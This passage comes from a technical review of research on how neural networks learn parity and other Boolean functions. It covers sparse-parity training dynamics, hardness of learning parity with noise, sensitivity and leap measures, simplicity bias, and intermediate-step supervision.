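The effect of extra input bits therefore depends heavily on k. Going from 50 to 100 bits multiplies the number of three-bit sets by about eight and the number of ten-bit sets by about 1,700. If half the bits matter, adding two bits nearly quadruples the number of sets.

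### Experiments on sparse parities

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports the founding experiments on how training handles this search. The researchers trained networks on parities of two, three or four bits out of 10, 20 or 30, with new random examples at every step. The networks included ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons, transformers, single neurons with a wave-shaped activation function, and "PolyNets", which multiply k weighted sums together.

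For nearly every combination of network, batch size, loss function and type of initial weights, at least five of 25 runs got all 8,192 test strings right within 100,000 steps, using the best of four step sizes. That is a low bar, but most of the designs succeeded very consistently with large enough batches. The transformers and the narrowest ReLU networks needed batches of at least 16 examples.

A perfect score on 8,192 strings is strong evidence that a network has found the hidden bits, but it doesn't prove that the network is exact, because a network with an error rate of 0.01% would often get all 8,192 right.

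The number of training steps grew roughly as d raised to a small multiple of k, where d is the input length and k is the number of bits that determine the parity. This is close to the limit from statistical query theory. When Barak and colleagues extended some experiments to longer inputs, the number of steps grew faster, so extrapolating from small cases would underestimate the training needed for large ones.

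In most runs, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly to 100%. Anyone who stopped such a run early would have concluded that the network was learning nothing.

### Hidden progress before the jump

Training does not seem to work by trying out parameters at random until it happens on the right ones. If it did, success would be equally likely at every step, and about 7% of runs would finish within a tenth of the median time. Barak and colleagues timed a million runs and found none that finished this early. They also found that a run's length depended mostly on its initial weights and little on which examples it received.

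Their explanation is that the gradient contains a weak but consistent signal about which bits matter. Suppose a ReLU neuron's weights all start at 1 and the loss is -F(x)y. Apart from its sign, the gradient for the weight on bit i is the correlation between y·x_i and whether the neuron is active. With bits coded as 1 and -1, y is the product of the k hidden bits. If bit i is one of them, multiplying y by x_i cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k - 1 bits. Otherwise, multiplying by x_i adds a bit and gives a parity of k + 1 bits.

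The neuron is active when more than half of the recoded bits are 1. This majority rule correlates more strongly with small parities than with large ones, provided that their sizes are odd. For a four-bit parity of 31 bits, the correlation has a size of about 0.0025 for each relevant bit and 0.0003 for each irrelevant one. Barak and colleagues call this difference a *Fourier gap*. An average over a few hundred thousand examples is enough to reveal it here, and SGD can build up similar information over many small steps. (When k is odd, k - 1 and k + 1 are both even, and these correlations are zero unless the neuron adds a constant to its sum.)

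The multipliers on relevant bits therefore drift steadily in one direction, while the others move back and forth at random. To detect this drift, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest distance any multiplier had moved from its initial value. This distance increased throughout the flat period, and faster than random movement alone would have caused.

A simplified PolyNet shows why steady progress can leave accuracy almost unchanged. Suppose 400 input bits are split into four groups of 100, with one relevant bit in each group. The network computes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the four sums together. All the weights start at 1. If the gradient is an exact average over all inputs, the weights on irrelevant bits never change. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other three, so if all four equal v, the rate is v^3. Growth accelerates, and v becomes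 infinite after a finite time.

| Share of that time elapsed | Multiplier on each relevant bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 50.03% |
| 94% | 4 | 50.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 61% |
| 99.75% | 20 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 30 | 99.5% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 100% |

For most of the run, the 99 irrelevant bits in each group affect the sum more than the relevant bit does. The network must also get the signs of all four sums right, or an even number of them wrong, so accuracy stays close to 50% until each sum is fairly reliable. Once the multiplier reaches 100, the relevant bit outweighs the other 99 combined, and the network is right on every possible string.

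Barak and colleagues prove that for parities of three or more bits, the share of time this kind of network spends with an error rate of at least 49% approaches 100% as the groups grow. However, wide networks whose neurons raise their sums to the power k improved steadily from the start instead of jumping.

### Trading data for width, time and luck

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that gradient-based training can learn a parity of k bits, out of d input bits, from about d^(k-1) examples, leaving out logarithmic factors and factors that depend only on k. For a three-bit parity, this number rises from 2,500 at 50 input bits to 10,000 at 100. For a five-bit parity, it rises from about 6 million to 100 million.

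Their method, *sign SGD*, moves each multiplier by the same amount in the direction that lowers the loss, unless its gradient is below a threshold. The threshold removes most of the noise from irrelevant bits. Training takes about log d steps, each with a batch of about d^(k-1) examples. The earlier proof by Barak and colleagues needed about d^(k+1) examples.

The new bound matches the statistical query limit of about d^k queries, because each example contributes d numbers to a neuron's gradient and each number counts as a query. But the neurons in the proof raise their sums to the power k, so the designer has to know the size of the parity in advance. The proof also requires k to be at most a constant multiple of √d, which excludes parities of half the bits when d is large. It guarantees only that the error is small, not that it is zero.

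Edelman and colleagues describe a more general trade-off. They prove that some k-bit parity will defeat training unless

(number of parameters) × (number of steps) × (number of examples)

is at least about half of C(d, k) multiplied by the probability of success, leaving out logarithmic factors. A researcher can therefore compensate for a shortage of one resource with more of another, or accept a low chance of success and try many times. This condition is necessary but far from sufficient. For three bits out of 50, the product only has to reach 9,800, and a network with 200 hidden neurons has more parameters than that.

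The trade-off was tested in about 200,000 training runs, using networks with 10 to 100,000 hidden neurons and fixed training sets of 100 to a million examples. Wide networks learned the rule perfectly from far fewer than d^k examples. Widening the network always helped, even though a larger network has more capacity to memorise its training set.

Extra width helps because a wider network is more likely to contain neurons with lucky initial weights. Suppose each neuron starts with nonzero weights on ten random bits out of 50. About one neuron in 1,100 will then include all four bits of a hidden four-bit parity. That neuron needs far fewer examples to find them, because it has to distinguish them from only six other bits instead of 46. Barak and colleagues saw less benefit from extra width, which made training times more consistent but did not keep shortening them, even with three million neurons.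 But their networks received new examples at every step, so they were never short of data.

With small training sets, both groups observed *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. A network that has fitted its training set but has low test accuracy may therefore still improve with further training. Edelman and colleagues also found that adding examples sometimes made success less likely and training slower, although this did not happen in wider networks.

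### When half of the bits matter

Sparse parities are a poor guide to truth tables, where the parity that matters covers every bit. The most direct recent measurements for large parities come from *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026). Paren trained a layered ReLU network with 320 neurons per hidden layer and a three-layer transformer with about 35 times as many parameters, both on the parity of a hidden half of the bits. Each result is an average over at least five runs.

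With 8,000 examples and 10,000 training steps, the layered network and the transformer were both reliable up to 16 bits. With ten times as many examples and the same number of steps, the layered network was reliable up to 22 bits. The transformer did worse with the extra data unless it also trained for more steps.

| Input bits | 8,000 examples, 10,000 steps | 80,000 examples, 10,000 steps | 80,000 examples, 100,000 steps | 240,000 examples, 300,000 steps |
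|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 14 | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 18 | 75.7% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 59.7% | 49.9% | 70.4% | 100% |
| 22 | 51.0% | 49.9% | 60.0% | 70.2% |

These are the transformer's test accuracies. At 24 bits, it scored 49.9% even with 240,000 examples and 300,000 steps.

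The intermediate scores probably come from averaging runs that mostly either learned the rule completely or stayed at chance. Two perfect runs and three at chance average 70%, one perfect run and four at chance average 60%, and several of the scores are close to these values. If so, the average reflects how often training works, and a researcher who needs one correct network could run the training again.

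Perfect scores at the shortest lengths are weak evidence of generalisation, because there are only 1,024 strings of ten bits and a random set of 8,000 examples contains nearly all of them. At 16 bits, the same number of examples covers about 11% of the strings, and the layered network's 80,000 examples at 22 bits cover less than 2%, so memorisation can't explain the results at these two lengths.

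### Too little data or too little training?

We can't tell why a network failed from test accuracy alone, but comparing it with training accuracy helps. Paren reports both for the transformer at 18 bits.

| Examples | Steps | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The transformer overfitted because 2,400 examples were too few for this kind of training, although about 30 would have been enough for Gaussian elimination.

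With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformer could not predict even its training labels because it had trained too little, not because it had overfit. Training for 100,000 steps solved the problem completely. Failure after a fixed number of steps is therefore weak evidence that a network can't learn a parity from the available data.

It is less obvious why more data should slow training. Paren attributes this to the greater diversity of the examples, but results on the shortest inputs suggest a more specific cause. At 12 bits there are only 4,096 possible strings, so a random set of 80,000 examples almost certainly contains all of them. The transformer reached 97.5% on that set but stayed at chance when it received new random examples at every step, even though the number of different strings was the same in both cases.

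A fixed training set contains some strings more often than others, so the label correlates slightly with smaller groups of bits. These accidental correlations stay the same on every pass, which may give the gradient a consistent direction early in training. They average out when every step uses new examples. Paren cites a 2026 analysis by Jingwen Liu and colleagues, who also attribute faster training on small sets to sampling bias.

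If a small training set helps at first and a large one helps later, we can use them in that order. Paren tried this with 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, training the transformer on a tenth of the examples before switching to all of them. The best of the three schedules tested used the small set for 90% of the steps.

Paren also argues that larger training sets slow training even when the number of steps grows in proportion. At 22 bits, training accuracy fell from 90.4% with 24,000 examples to 77.1% with 240,000, but test accuracy rose from 59.7% to 70.2%. The fall in training accuracy doesn't show that the transformer was slower to find the rule, because a network can also reach high training accuracy by memorising, which is harder with a larger set.

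These measurements make the five-variable result of Ranga and colleagues more surprising. If their test tables were uniformly random, their network learned the parity of 32 bits with at least 96.2% accuracy from about 200,000 examples. Paren's layered network could handle six more bits when its training data increased tenfold. At that rate, 32 bits would take nearly four million examples. This is a rough extrapolation from two points, and learning the parity of a hidden half of the bits is a different task from learning the parity of all of them. But the gap between the two data requirements is consistent with the earlier suggestions that nonlinearity labels make parity easier to learn or that the tables were not uniformly random.

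### Inputs that offer an easier partial answer

Extra inputs can also make a parity harder to learn by providing a shortcut. Paren gave both networks a parity that always matched the label and five small parities, of two to six bits, that each matched it only 60% of the time. A majority vote of the five would match the label about 68% of the time.

With 8,000 examples, both networks fitted about 99.9% of their training labels. But they struggled to use the fully reliable parity once its input had at least ten bits, or at least 14 when the small parities had only two bits each. Without the distracting inputs, both had learned a 16-bit problem from the same number of examples. The networks apparently learned the easier small parities and memorised the exceptions.

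Predicting nonlinearity may allow a similar shortcut, since a network can greatly reduce its error by learning the approximate value without the parity. The comparison is imperfect because the approximate value is part of the right answer, whereas the small parities were only unreliable clues to it.

### Wrong labels

Gaussian elimination needs correct labels because every subtraction combines the errors of two equations. If 10% of labels are wrong, a combination of ten equations is wrong about 45% of the time. Researchers call finding the hidden set from data with some wrong labels *learning parity with noise*.

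Gradient descent tolerates wrong labels much better than elimination does. If a share p of the labels is wrong, each correlation with the label shrinks by a factor of 1 - 2p but still points in the same direction. With 49% of labels wrong, the correlations are 50 times smaller, and detecting them takes about 2,500 times as many examples. Barak and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden ReLU neurons on the parity of three bits out of 50, and the networks found the three bits even with 49% of labels wrong, though training with a constant step size did not always reach perfect accuracy. Since elimination would fail completely on such labels, the result is also evidence that networks don't use it to learn parities from correct labels.

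For parities of half the bits, Paren found that the layered network often memorised wrong labels, while the transformer was more likely to find the rule despite them. But longer inputs hurt the transformer more than the layered network. These differences may not be due to architecture alone, because Paren trained only the transformer with *weight decay* and *dropout*, two standard methods of discouraging memorisation.

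### How hard is noisy parity?

Learning parity with noise is assumed, but not proven, to be difficult. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the assumption for a hidden set chosen uniformly at random and a fixed noise rate below one half. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, can find the set with a constant probability of success for all large enough d.

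Faster methods than trying every set do exist. The Blum-Kalai-Wasserman algorithm limits the build-up of errors by combining only a few equations at a time. For 64 bits, it could work as follows:

1. Divide the bits into four blocks of 16.
2. Subtract pairs of examples that agree on the whole first block, which removes that block from the equations.
3. Do the same for the second and third blocks. Each remaining equation combines eight examples and involves only the last 16 bits.
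4. Test all 65,536 possibilities for those bits, and choose the one that fits the most equations.

With 10% of labels wrong, each final equation is wrong about 42% of the time, so a few thousand equations are enough to identify the right possibility. The procedure needs roughly 200,000 examples, and repeating it for the other blocks gives the rest of the hidden set. Noisy parity on 64 bits is therefore easy for a suitable program. The assumption is about how the difficulty grows as inputs are added, and it implies nothing about truth tables as short as those of six-variable functions.

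According to *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026), this algorithm needs 2^(O(d/log d)) examples and a similar amount of time. Lyubashevsky's later version needs only slightly more than d examples, but takes 2^(O(d/log log d)) time. Both are only slightly faster than exponential. The 2026 paper gives the first subexponential algorithm for a related task, *refutation*, or certifying that no hidden set fits a system of random equations much better than chance, but its running time is still far from polynomial.

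No result from 2026 appears to have broken the assumption that learning parity with noise is hard. The closest development concerns *learning with errors*, a similar problem that uses arithmetic modulo a larger number instead of modulo 2, with small random errors. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) notes the similarity. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for some versions of learning with errors that have extra algebraic structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, says that Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers and no better quantum attack on the unstructured versions. The standard form of learning parity with noise also lacks this structure.

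If someone found a fast algorithm for noisy parity, Abbe and Boix-Adserà's result on counting ones modulo 4 would lose its support. The statistical query bounds would still hold, because they don't assume that noisy parity is hard.

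## Which Boolean functions do networks learn easily?

Networks learn many Boolean functions far more easily than parity. Researchers have proposed several measures of how hard a function is to learn. Most rank full parity as the hardest or close to it, but their rankings of many functions of intermediate difficulty differ.

### The average over all functions

Suppose a network is trained on some rows of a Boolean function's truth table and has to predict the output for another row. Of all the functions that fit the training rows, exactly half output 0 on the unseen row and half output 1, so any prediction is right for half of them. Averaged over all Boolean functions, accuracy on unseen rows is therefore 50% for every architecture and training method. A network that beats chance on some functions must do worse than chance on others, so success depends on whether the training method favours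 the function being learned.

Franco (2001), in *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions related to their implementation*, proved this and measured it. He trained a network with seven hidden neurons on each of the 65,536 functions of four variables. For each function, he used eight of the truth table's 16 rows for training, four to decide when to stop, and four for testing. He grouped the functions by how often flipping one input bit changes the output, which is the average sensitivity divided by n.

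| Share of neighbours with different outputs | Functions | Accuracy on unseen rows | Passes through the data until training error fell to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 2 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 96 | 88% | 13 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 424 | 83% | 42 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 8,416 | 65% | 67 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 13,568 | 55% | 88 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 34,092 | 46% | 114 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 8,416 | 41% | 137 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 424 | 40% | 158 |
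| 0.8 to 0.9 | 96 | 35% | 195 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 2 | 50% | 208 |

The first two functions are the constants and the last two are parity and its complement. Accuracy averaged over all functions is necessarily 50%. It falls below 50% where neighbouring inputs usually have different outputs, presumably because training favours functions that give neighbouring inputs the same output. Parity and its complement break this trend, but they are only two functions with four test rows each, so they are weak evidence against it.

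The same pattern held for all 512 functions of eight variables that depend only on the number of ones in the input. Franco also built eight-variable functions that match parity in some regions and its complement in others. Accuracy on these functions stayed between 45% and 49%, whether the network had one hidden neuron or 45.

In a random function, about half of all pairs of neighbouring inputs have different outputs, and nearly all functions come close to that share as n grows. The functions that networks learn well are therefore rare.

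### Three ways to measure difficulty

The Walsh numbers of a function, divided by N, are its *Fourier coefficients*. They let us write any function as a weighted sum of parities. For example, AND on two variables has the Walsh spectrum (2, 2, 2, -2), so in the coding with 1 and -1 it equals (1 + x1 + x2 - x1x2)/2. The *Fourier degree* is the number of variables in the largest parity that appears, which is 2 for AND. (This differs from the algebraic degree. Full parity has algebraic degree 1 but the highest possible Fourier degree.)

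Average sensitivity also depends on the size of each coefficient. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) uses the fact that average sensitivity equals the sum, over all the parities in the function, of the squared coefficient times the number of variables in that parity. The formula also works for functions with outputs other than 1 and -1, if we divide by the variance of the output to make the functions comparable.

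The third measure, *leap*, reflects whether a network can find the relevant variables a few at a time. We put the function's parities in the order that introduces new variables as gradually as possible. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one parity introduces.

| Function | Formula | Fourier degree | Average sensitivity, divided by variance | Leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three bits | (x1 + x2 + x3 - x1x2x3)/2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
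| Staircase | x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Parity of three bits | x1x2x3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Majority has an average sensitivity of 3 × 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5. Its leap is 1 because the terms x1, x2 and x3 each add one new variable and x1x2x3 then adds none. All three functions have the same Fourier degree, but parity is the hardest by the other two measures.

### Why a staircase is easier to climb

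Suppose that the three relevant bits are hidden among d random bits. If the target is the staircase function, gradient descent can find them one at a time:

1. The target correlates with x1 but with no other single bit, so the multipliers on x1 grow first.
2. A neuron that already depends on x1 can detect the target's correlation with x1x2, so its multiplier on x2 grows next.
3. A neuron that depends on both can detect the correlation with x1x2x3, which reveals x3.

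The parity x1x2x3 is uncorrelated with any single bit or pair of bits, so the network must find all three bits together from a much weaker signal.

Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues introduced the idea in *The staircase property* (2021) and proved that a layer-by-layer training method learns such functions in polynomial time. As *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) states their original condition, each of the function's parities on two or more variables must contain another of its parities with one fewer variable. Majority fails this condition because it has no two-variable parities.

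The *merged-staircase* condition is looser, since each parity can build on all the variables introduced so far. It is equivalent to a leap of at most 1, and majority meets it. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proves that wide two-layer networks, trained by SGD under certain conditions, can learn a function of a few hidden bits from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function is merged-staircase. The condition is also nearly sufficient. One exception is x1 + x2 + x1x3 + x2x4. Swapping x1 with x2 and x3 with x4 leaves this function unchanged, so training treats x1 and x2 alike, and the network can't learn that x3 is multiplied by x1 and not by x2. Such exceptions depend on exact coincidences between the coefficients, so almost any change to the coefficients removes them.

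In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) conjecture that for larger leaps, training takes about d^(leap - 1) steps, or about d if that is larger, with a new example at each step. At 100 bits, this means about 100 steps for the staircase and 10,000 for the three-bit parity, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Methods that train only a linear layer on fixed features need a number of examples proportional to d^3 for both functions, or about a million, because their difficulty depends on the Fourier degree. Degree is a poor measure of difficulty for networks that also train their first layer.

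An extra term can therefore make a large parity much easier to learn. Under the conjecture, learning x1x2x3x4x5x6 with 100 input bits takes about ten billion steps, but learning x1x2x3 + x1x2x3x4x5x6 takes only about 10,000. In a simulation with 100 input bits, a 300-neuron network trained on a sum of four nested parities (of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits) learned them one after another, with a plateau before each drop in error.

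The general conjecture remains unproven. The 2023 proof covers only two-layer networks, Gaussian inputs and a restricted set of functions, and it uses a modified SGD that trains one layer at a time and limits the multipliers. The theory also assumes that the number of relevant bits stays fixed as d grows. With many relevant bits, a function can have a leap of 1 and still be hard. For example, a function may include single-bit terms that let the network quickly identify every relevant bit, but also a large parity of those bits, which the network still has to compute.

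### The bias toward simple functions

Some of the preference for simple functions exists before training begins. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random parameter settings for ten-layer networks and recorded which Boolean function of five variables each one computed. Simple functions, whose truth tables compress well, appeared far more often than complex ones. If all 4.3 billion functions were equally likely, any given function would have only about a 2% chance of appearing in the sample at all.

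The strength of this bias depends on the initial weights. When Mingard and colleagues drew them from a much wider distribution, most random networks computed complex functions, because the bias toward individual simple functions was too weak to make up for the far greater number of complex ones.

Whether parity is simple depends on how complexity is measured. A very short program can generate its truth table at any size (for four variables, the table is 0110100110010110). *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) links the smallest parameters that can represent a function to the length of the shortest program for it, and parity is simple by that measure. But the same paper reports an equivalence, for a restricted kind of two-layer network, between a function's complexity for the network and the size of its formula as an OR of ANDs. Parity on d variables is extremely complex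 by that measure, because the formula needs one AND for each of the 2^(d-1) strings with an odd number of ones. A preference for simplicity therefore explains the difficulty of learning parity only under a measure that makes parity complex, such as formula size.

### Steep minima in transformers

Hahn and Rofin explain why average sensitivity is a suitable measure for transformers. They prove that if a transformer computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs, small random changes to its parameters usually alter its answers. If its outputs are 1 and -1 and the inputs are long enough, the mean squared change in the output is at least the average sensitivity divided by d, minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the transformer's width. This holds however small the parameter changes are.

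For parity the ratio is 1, the same squared change as replacing every right answer with 0, which favors neither answer. For majority the ratio falls toward zero as d grows, because average sensitivity grows only with √d. The right parameters for parity therefore lie in a very narrow valley of the loss. Chiang and Cholak found such a valley around their hand-built solution, and the theorem implies that every transformer that computes parity on long inputs lies in one. The transformer has to magnify each bit's small effect on an attention average, and slight changes to the parameters disrupt this.

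Hahn and Rofin tested this by training transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The steepness around the solutions rose steadily with input length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits, and hardly rose with length. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that did not converge, so these figures don't measure how often training found a solution. In successful runs on 25-bit parity, the steepness jumped just as the loss fell to zero.

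They also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 truth-table rows of random ten-variable functions. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, and the gap was largest with the fewest examples. A transformer trained on all 1,024 rows of one of these learned functions reached a flatter minimum than one trained on all rows of the true function. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reports that Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar association between low sensitivity and flat minima for non-Boolean functions.

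The theorem does not directly apply to the layered networks that Ranga and colleagues used. It also describes the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes, and it gives no input length at which the difficulty should begin.

### Noisy inputs as a test of the bias

In the experiments above, simplicity might just be a side effect of having too little data. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) separated simplicity from lack of data by flipping some input bits at random after computing each label. They then tested whether the trained models were right on inputs with no flipped bits.

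When inputs are noisy, a simpler function often predicts better than the true one. For example, if each bit of a four-bit string has a 20% chance of being flipped, then even when the noisy string is 1111, the original was 1111 only 41% of the time. Always answering 0 therefore predicts the AND of the original bits with the fewest errors, so a model that minimises its error on the noisy data will not learn AND.

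Parity and majority of an odd number of bits are exceptions, because the best prediction from the noisy string is still its own parity or majority. For four-bit parity with 10% of bits flipped, that prediction is correct 70.5% of the time. Transformers learned these functions from noisy inputs more reliably than LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, though both failed in many runs on four-bit parity. But transformers usually failed to learn random functions that depend on five to eight bits, in a test of 3,200 such functions, even though their accuracy on new noisy inputs was close to the best possible.

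In the most informative experiment, a much less sensitive function was slightly more accurate on noisy inputs than the target, and transformers learned that function. When Peters and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded high sensitivity, transformers learned the target instead. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing how sensitivity was rewarded changed what the transformers learned. However, the added term worked only within a narrow range of strengths, and it failed when the less sensitive function was much more accurate on the noisy data.

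### Turning simplicity into a guarantee

A generalisation bound is a limit on how much worse a network can do on new inputs than on its training set. In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive such a bound from the Fourier coefficients of the target function. They construct a transformer that computes the function exactly and show that the steepness of the loss at its parameters grows at most in proportion to the number of parities in the function times the cube of the function's degree. Their generalisation bound applies to a trained network if its parameters are no larger, and its loss no steeper, than those of the constructed transformer.

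That assumption held in their experiments, where both quantities were about 100 times lower in trained transformers than in the hand-built one. The gap between training and test error also grew faster than linearly with the degree, as the bound predicts. They tested degrees 1 to 5, and 5 was the highest at which training converged.

The fully proven version of the bound is very loose. For ten two-bit parities on 20-bit inputs, it becomes informative at about two billion examples, but there are only about a million different 20-bit strings. A version that replaces one term with measurements is informative at 8,192 examples.

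These experiments can't show whether degree is the best measure, because every function in them was a sum of parities of the same size. For such functions, the degree, the scaled average sensitivity and the leap all equal that size.

### Huge formulas that are easy to classify

In *Understanding Boolean Function Learnability on Deep Neural Networks*, Tavares, Avelar and colleagues (2020) report a result that seems to contradict all this. Networks with hidden layers of 200 and 100 neurons reached 100% accuracy on 13 logical formulas, the largest with 486,193 variables and 2.6 million clauses. A *clause* is an OR of variables or their negations, and a string satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true.

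The task was easier than the size of the formulas suggests. Tavares and colleagues aimed to collect 500 satisfying strings for each formula and mixed them with random strings that did not satisfy it. Satisfying strings share many regularities that random strings lack, so a network can tell them apart without checking every clause. Decision trees, which test one variable at a time, scored between 92.6% and 98.4%. A harder test would use strings that differ from a satisfying one in a single bit and violate only one clause, but random sampling almost never produces these when a formula has thousands of variables.

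Smaller formulas were harder, and the networks learned none of the 11,000 random ten-variable formulas perfectly, even with 256 hidden neurons. Tavares and colleagues suggest that this is because there were too few satisfying examples, and a calculation supports this. A clause of three variables rules out one string in eight, so a random formula with ten variables and 55 clauses has on average 1,024 × (7/8)^55, or about 0.7, satisfying strings. Formulas that have any usually have only a few, and the network has to recognise each one after training on the others.

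Their results also show that networks can be highly accurate without being exact. On one set of 100 formulas about colouring graphs, the mean accuracy was 99.79%, but the networks made errors on 74 of the formulas. On the other 26, they were correct on every sampled string but could still be wrong on strings outside the sample.

In a more demanding setting, *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* tested 10,000 random recurrent networks of five neurons on 2,000 functions of five variables. The networks varied widely in accuracy, and most could not compute most of the functions exactly.

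### The inner product

The *Boolean inner product* takes two strings of p bits, counts the positions where both have a 1, and outputs the parity of that count. It is the parity of p ANDs on separate pairs of bits, so each of its Walsh numbers is a product of p Walsh numbers of AND. AND's Walsh numbers are all 2 or -2, so those of the inner product are all 2^p or -2^p. With n = 2p variables, 2^p is √N, so the function is bent, meaning it has the highest possible nonlinearity. At 16 variables, no affine function agrees with it on more than 50.2% of inputs.

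Erdal and Schwenker (2022), in *Learnability of the Boolean Innerproduct in Deep Neural Networks*, nevertheless trained networks that learned the function almost completely at 10, 12 and 14 variables. These networks had one hidden neuron for every input whose answer is 1, which takes 8,128 hidden neurons at 14 variables. A compact network with two hidden layers of p neurons can also represent the function exactly, but its average accuracy after training was 94% at best. Adding neurons to the first hidden layer helped much more than adding them to the second. Accuracy rose to as much as 99% when they replaced the first layer with one that applies the same two weights to every pair of bits, which builds in the pairing that the network would otherwise have to learn.

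These results are consistent with the counting argument because Erdal and Schwenker trained on the entire truth table. Their experiment tested whether networks could fit the function, not whether they could predict unseen rows. For the inner product, half of all pairs of neighbouring inputs have different outputs, as in a random function, so Franco's results give little reason to expect good predictions.

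Nonlinearity is also a poor guide to difficulty. Full parity is affine, so its nonlinearity is zero, yet it is one of the hardest functions to learn. In the same study, compact networks for parity lost about ten percentage points of accuracy as inputs grew from five to nine bits, even though they too trained on every input.

### Where the measures disagree

The inner product has the highest possible Fourier degree, a middling average sensitivity of n/2, and a leap of 1, the lowest for any non-constant function. The leap is low because every parity, including those of single bits, has a nonzero Fourier coefficient. But leap doesn't depend on the sizes of the coefficients, and with 16 variables each has a magnitude of only 1/256.

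Sensitivity and leap also rank some functions in opposite orders, because sensitivity doesn't measure how hard it is to find the relevant bits. Majority of 51 bits has an average sensitivity of about 5.7, compared with 3 for a parity of three hidden bits out of 51. But majority has a leap of 1 and every bit is correlated with the answer, while the parity has a leap of 3 and no single bit is correlated with the answer.

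Of the three measures, average sensitivity has the broadest experimental support. It predicted accuracy across all four-variable functions, and transformers showed a bias toward low sensitivity that researchers could partly reverse. But sensitivity isn't sufficient on its own. Franco found that networks' accuracy differed between families of eight-variable functions with the same sensitivity. Also counting inputs two bits apart removed this discrepancy for the two random families. Leap is more useful when only a few of many bits matter, though its support comes more from proofs than from experiments. Fourier degree is the weakest of the three for ordinary networks, because one tiny coefficient can raise it to the maximum.

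### Where nonlinearity falls on the scale

Nonlinearity, as a function of the N bits of a truth table, is less extreme than parity on these measures. Flipping any bit changes it by exactly 1, so its average sensitivity is N/4, or 16 at six variables. Dividing by the variance of 2.42 gives 6.6, compared with 64 for full parity, because each flip changes nonlinearity only a little relative to how much it varies between tables.

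The nonlinearity of f, as a function of f's truth table, has leap at least 4. Adding an affine function to f doesn't change the nonlinearity, so a parity of some of the table's rows can appear in the nonlinearity's Fourier expansion only if every affine function has an even number of ones on those rows. No set of one, two or three rows meets this condition. A set of four rows meets it if the rows' input strings add up to zero modulo 2, and there are 140 such sets for functions of four variables.

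For any four-variable function, let T be the number of these sets on which its truth table has an even number of ones, minus the number on which it has an odd number of ones. The best linear prediction of nonlinearity from T is about 3.83 - 0.0684T.

| Nonlinearity | Functions | T | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 140 | -5.74 |
| 1 | 512 | 70 | -0.96 |
| 2 | 3,840 | 28 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 17,920 | 6 | 3.42 |
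| 4 | 1,120 | 12 | 3.01 |
| 4 | 26,880 | -4 | 4.10 |
| 5 | 14,336 | -10 | 4.51 |
| 6 | 896 | -20 | 5.20 |

After rounding, the prediction is right for 62,976 of the 65,536 functions, or 96.1%. A network could therefore predict nonlinearity well at four variables by learning parities of only four bits. It would also get the parity of the whole 16-bit table right almost every time without computing it separately. It would be wrong on every affine function and every bent function. Nobody has checked whether the networks of Ranga and colleagues do anything like this. At six variables there are 10,416 such sets and many more possible values of T, so the same shortcut may give the exact answer much less often.

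## Do intermediate steps make parity learnable?

A staircase function is easier to learn than a large parity because its smaller terms guide training toward the larger ones. Researchers can provide similar guidance for parity by training a network on the intermediate steps of the calculation as well as the answer. Networks trained this way learn parities of 100 bits or more.

### Many easy targets instead of a hard one

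The *running parity* of a string lists the parity of its first bit, then of its first two bits, and so on. For 1011 it is 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last entry is the parity of the whole string. Each entry after the first depends on only two bits, the previous entry and the next bit of the string.

| Step | Previous entry | Next bit | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (start) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
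| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

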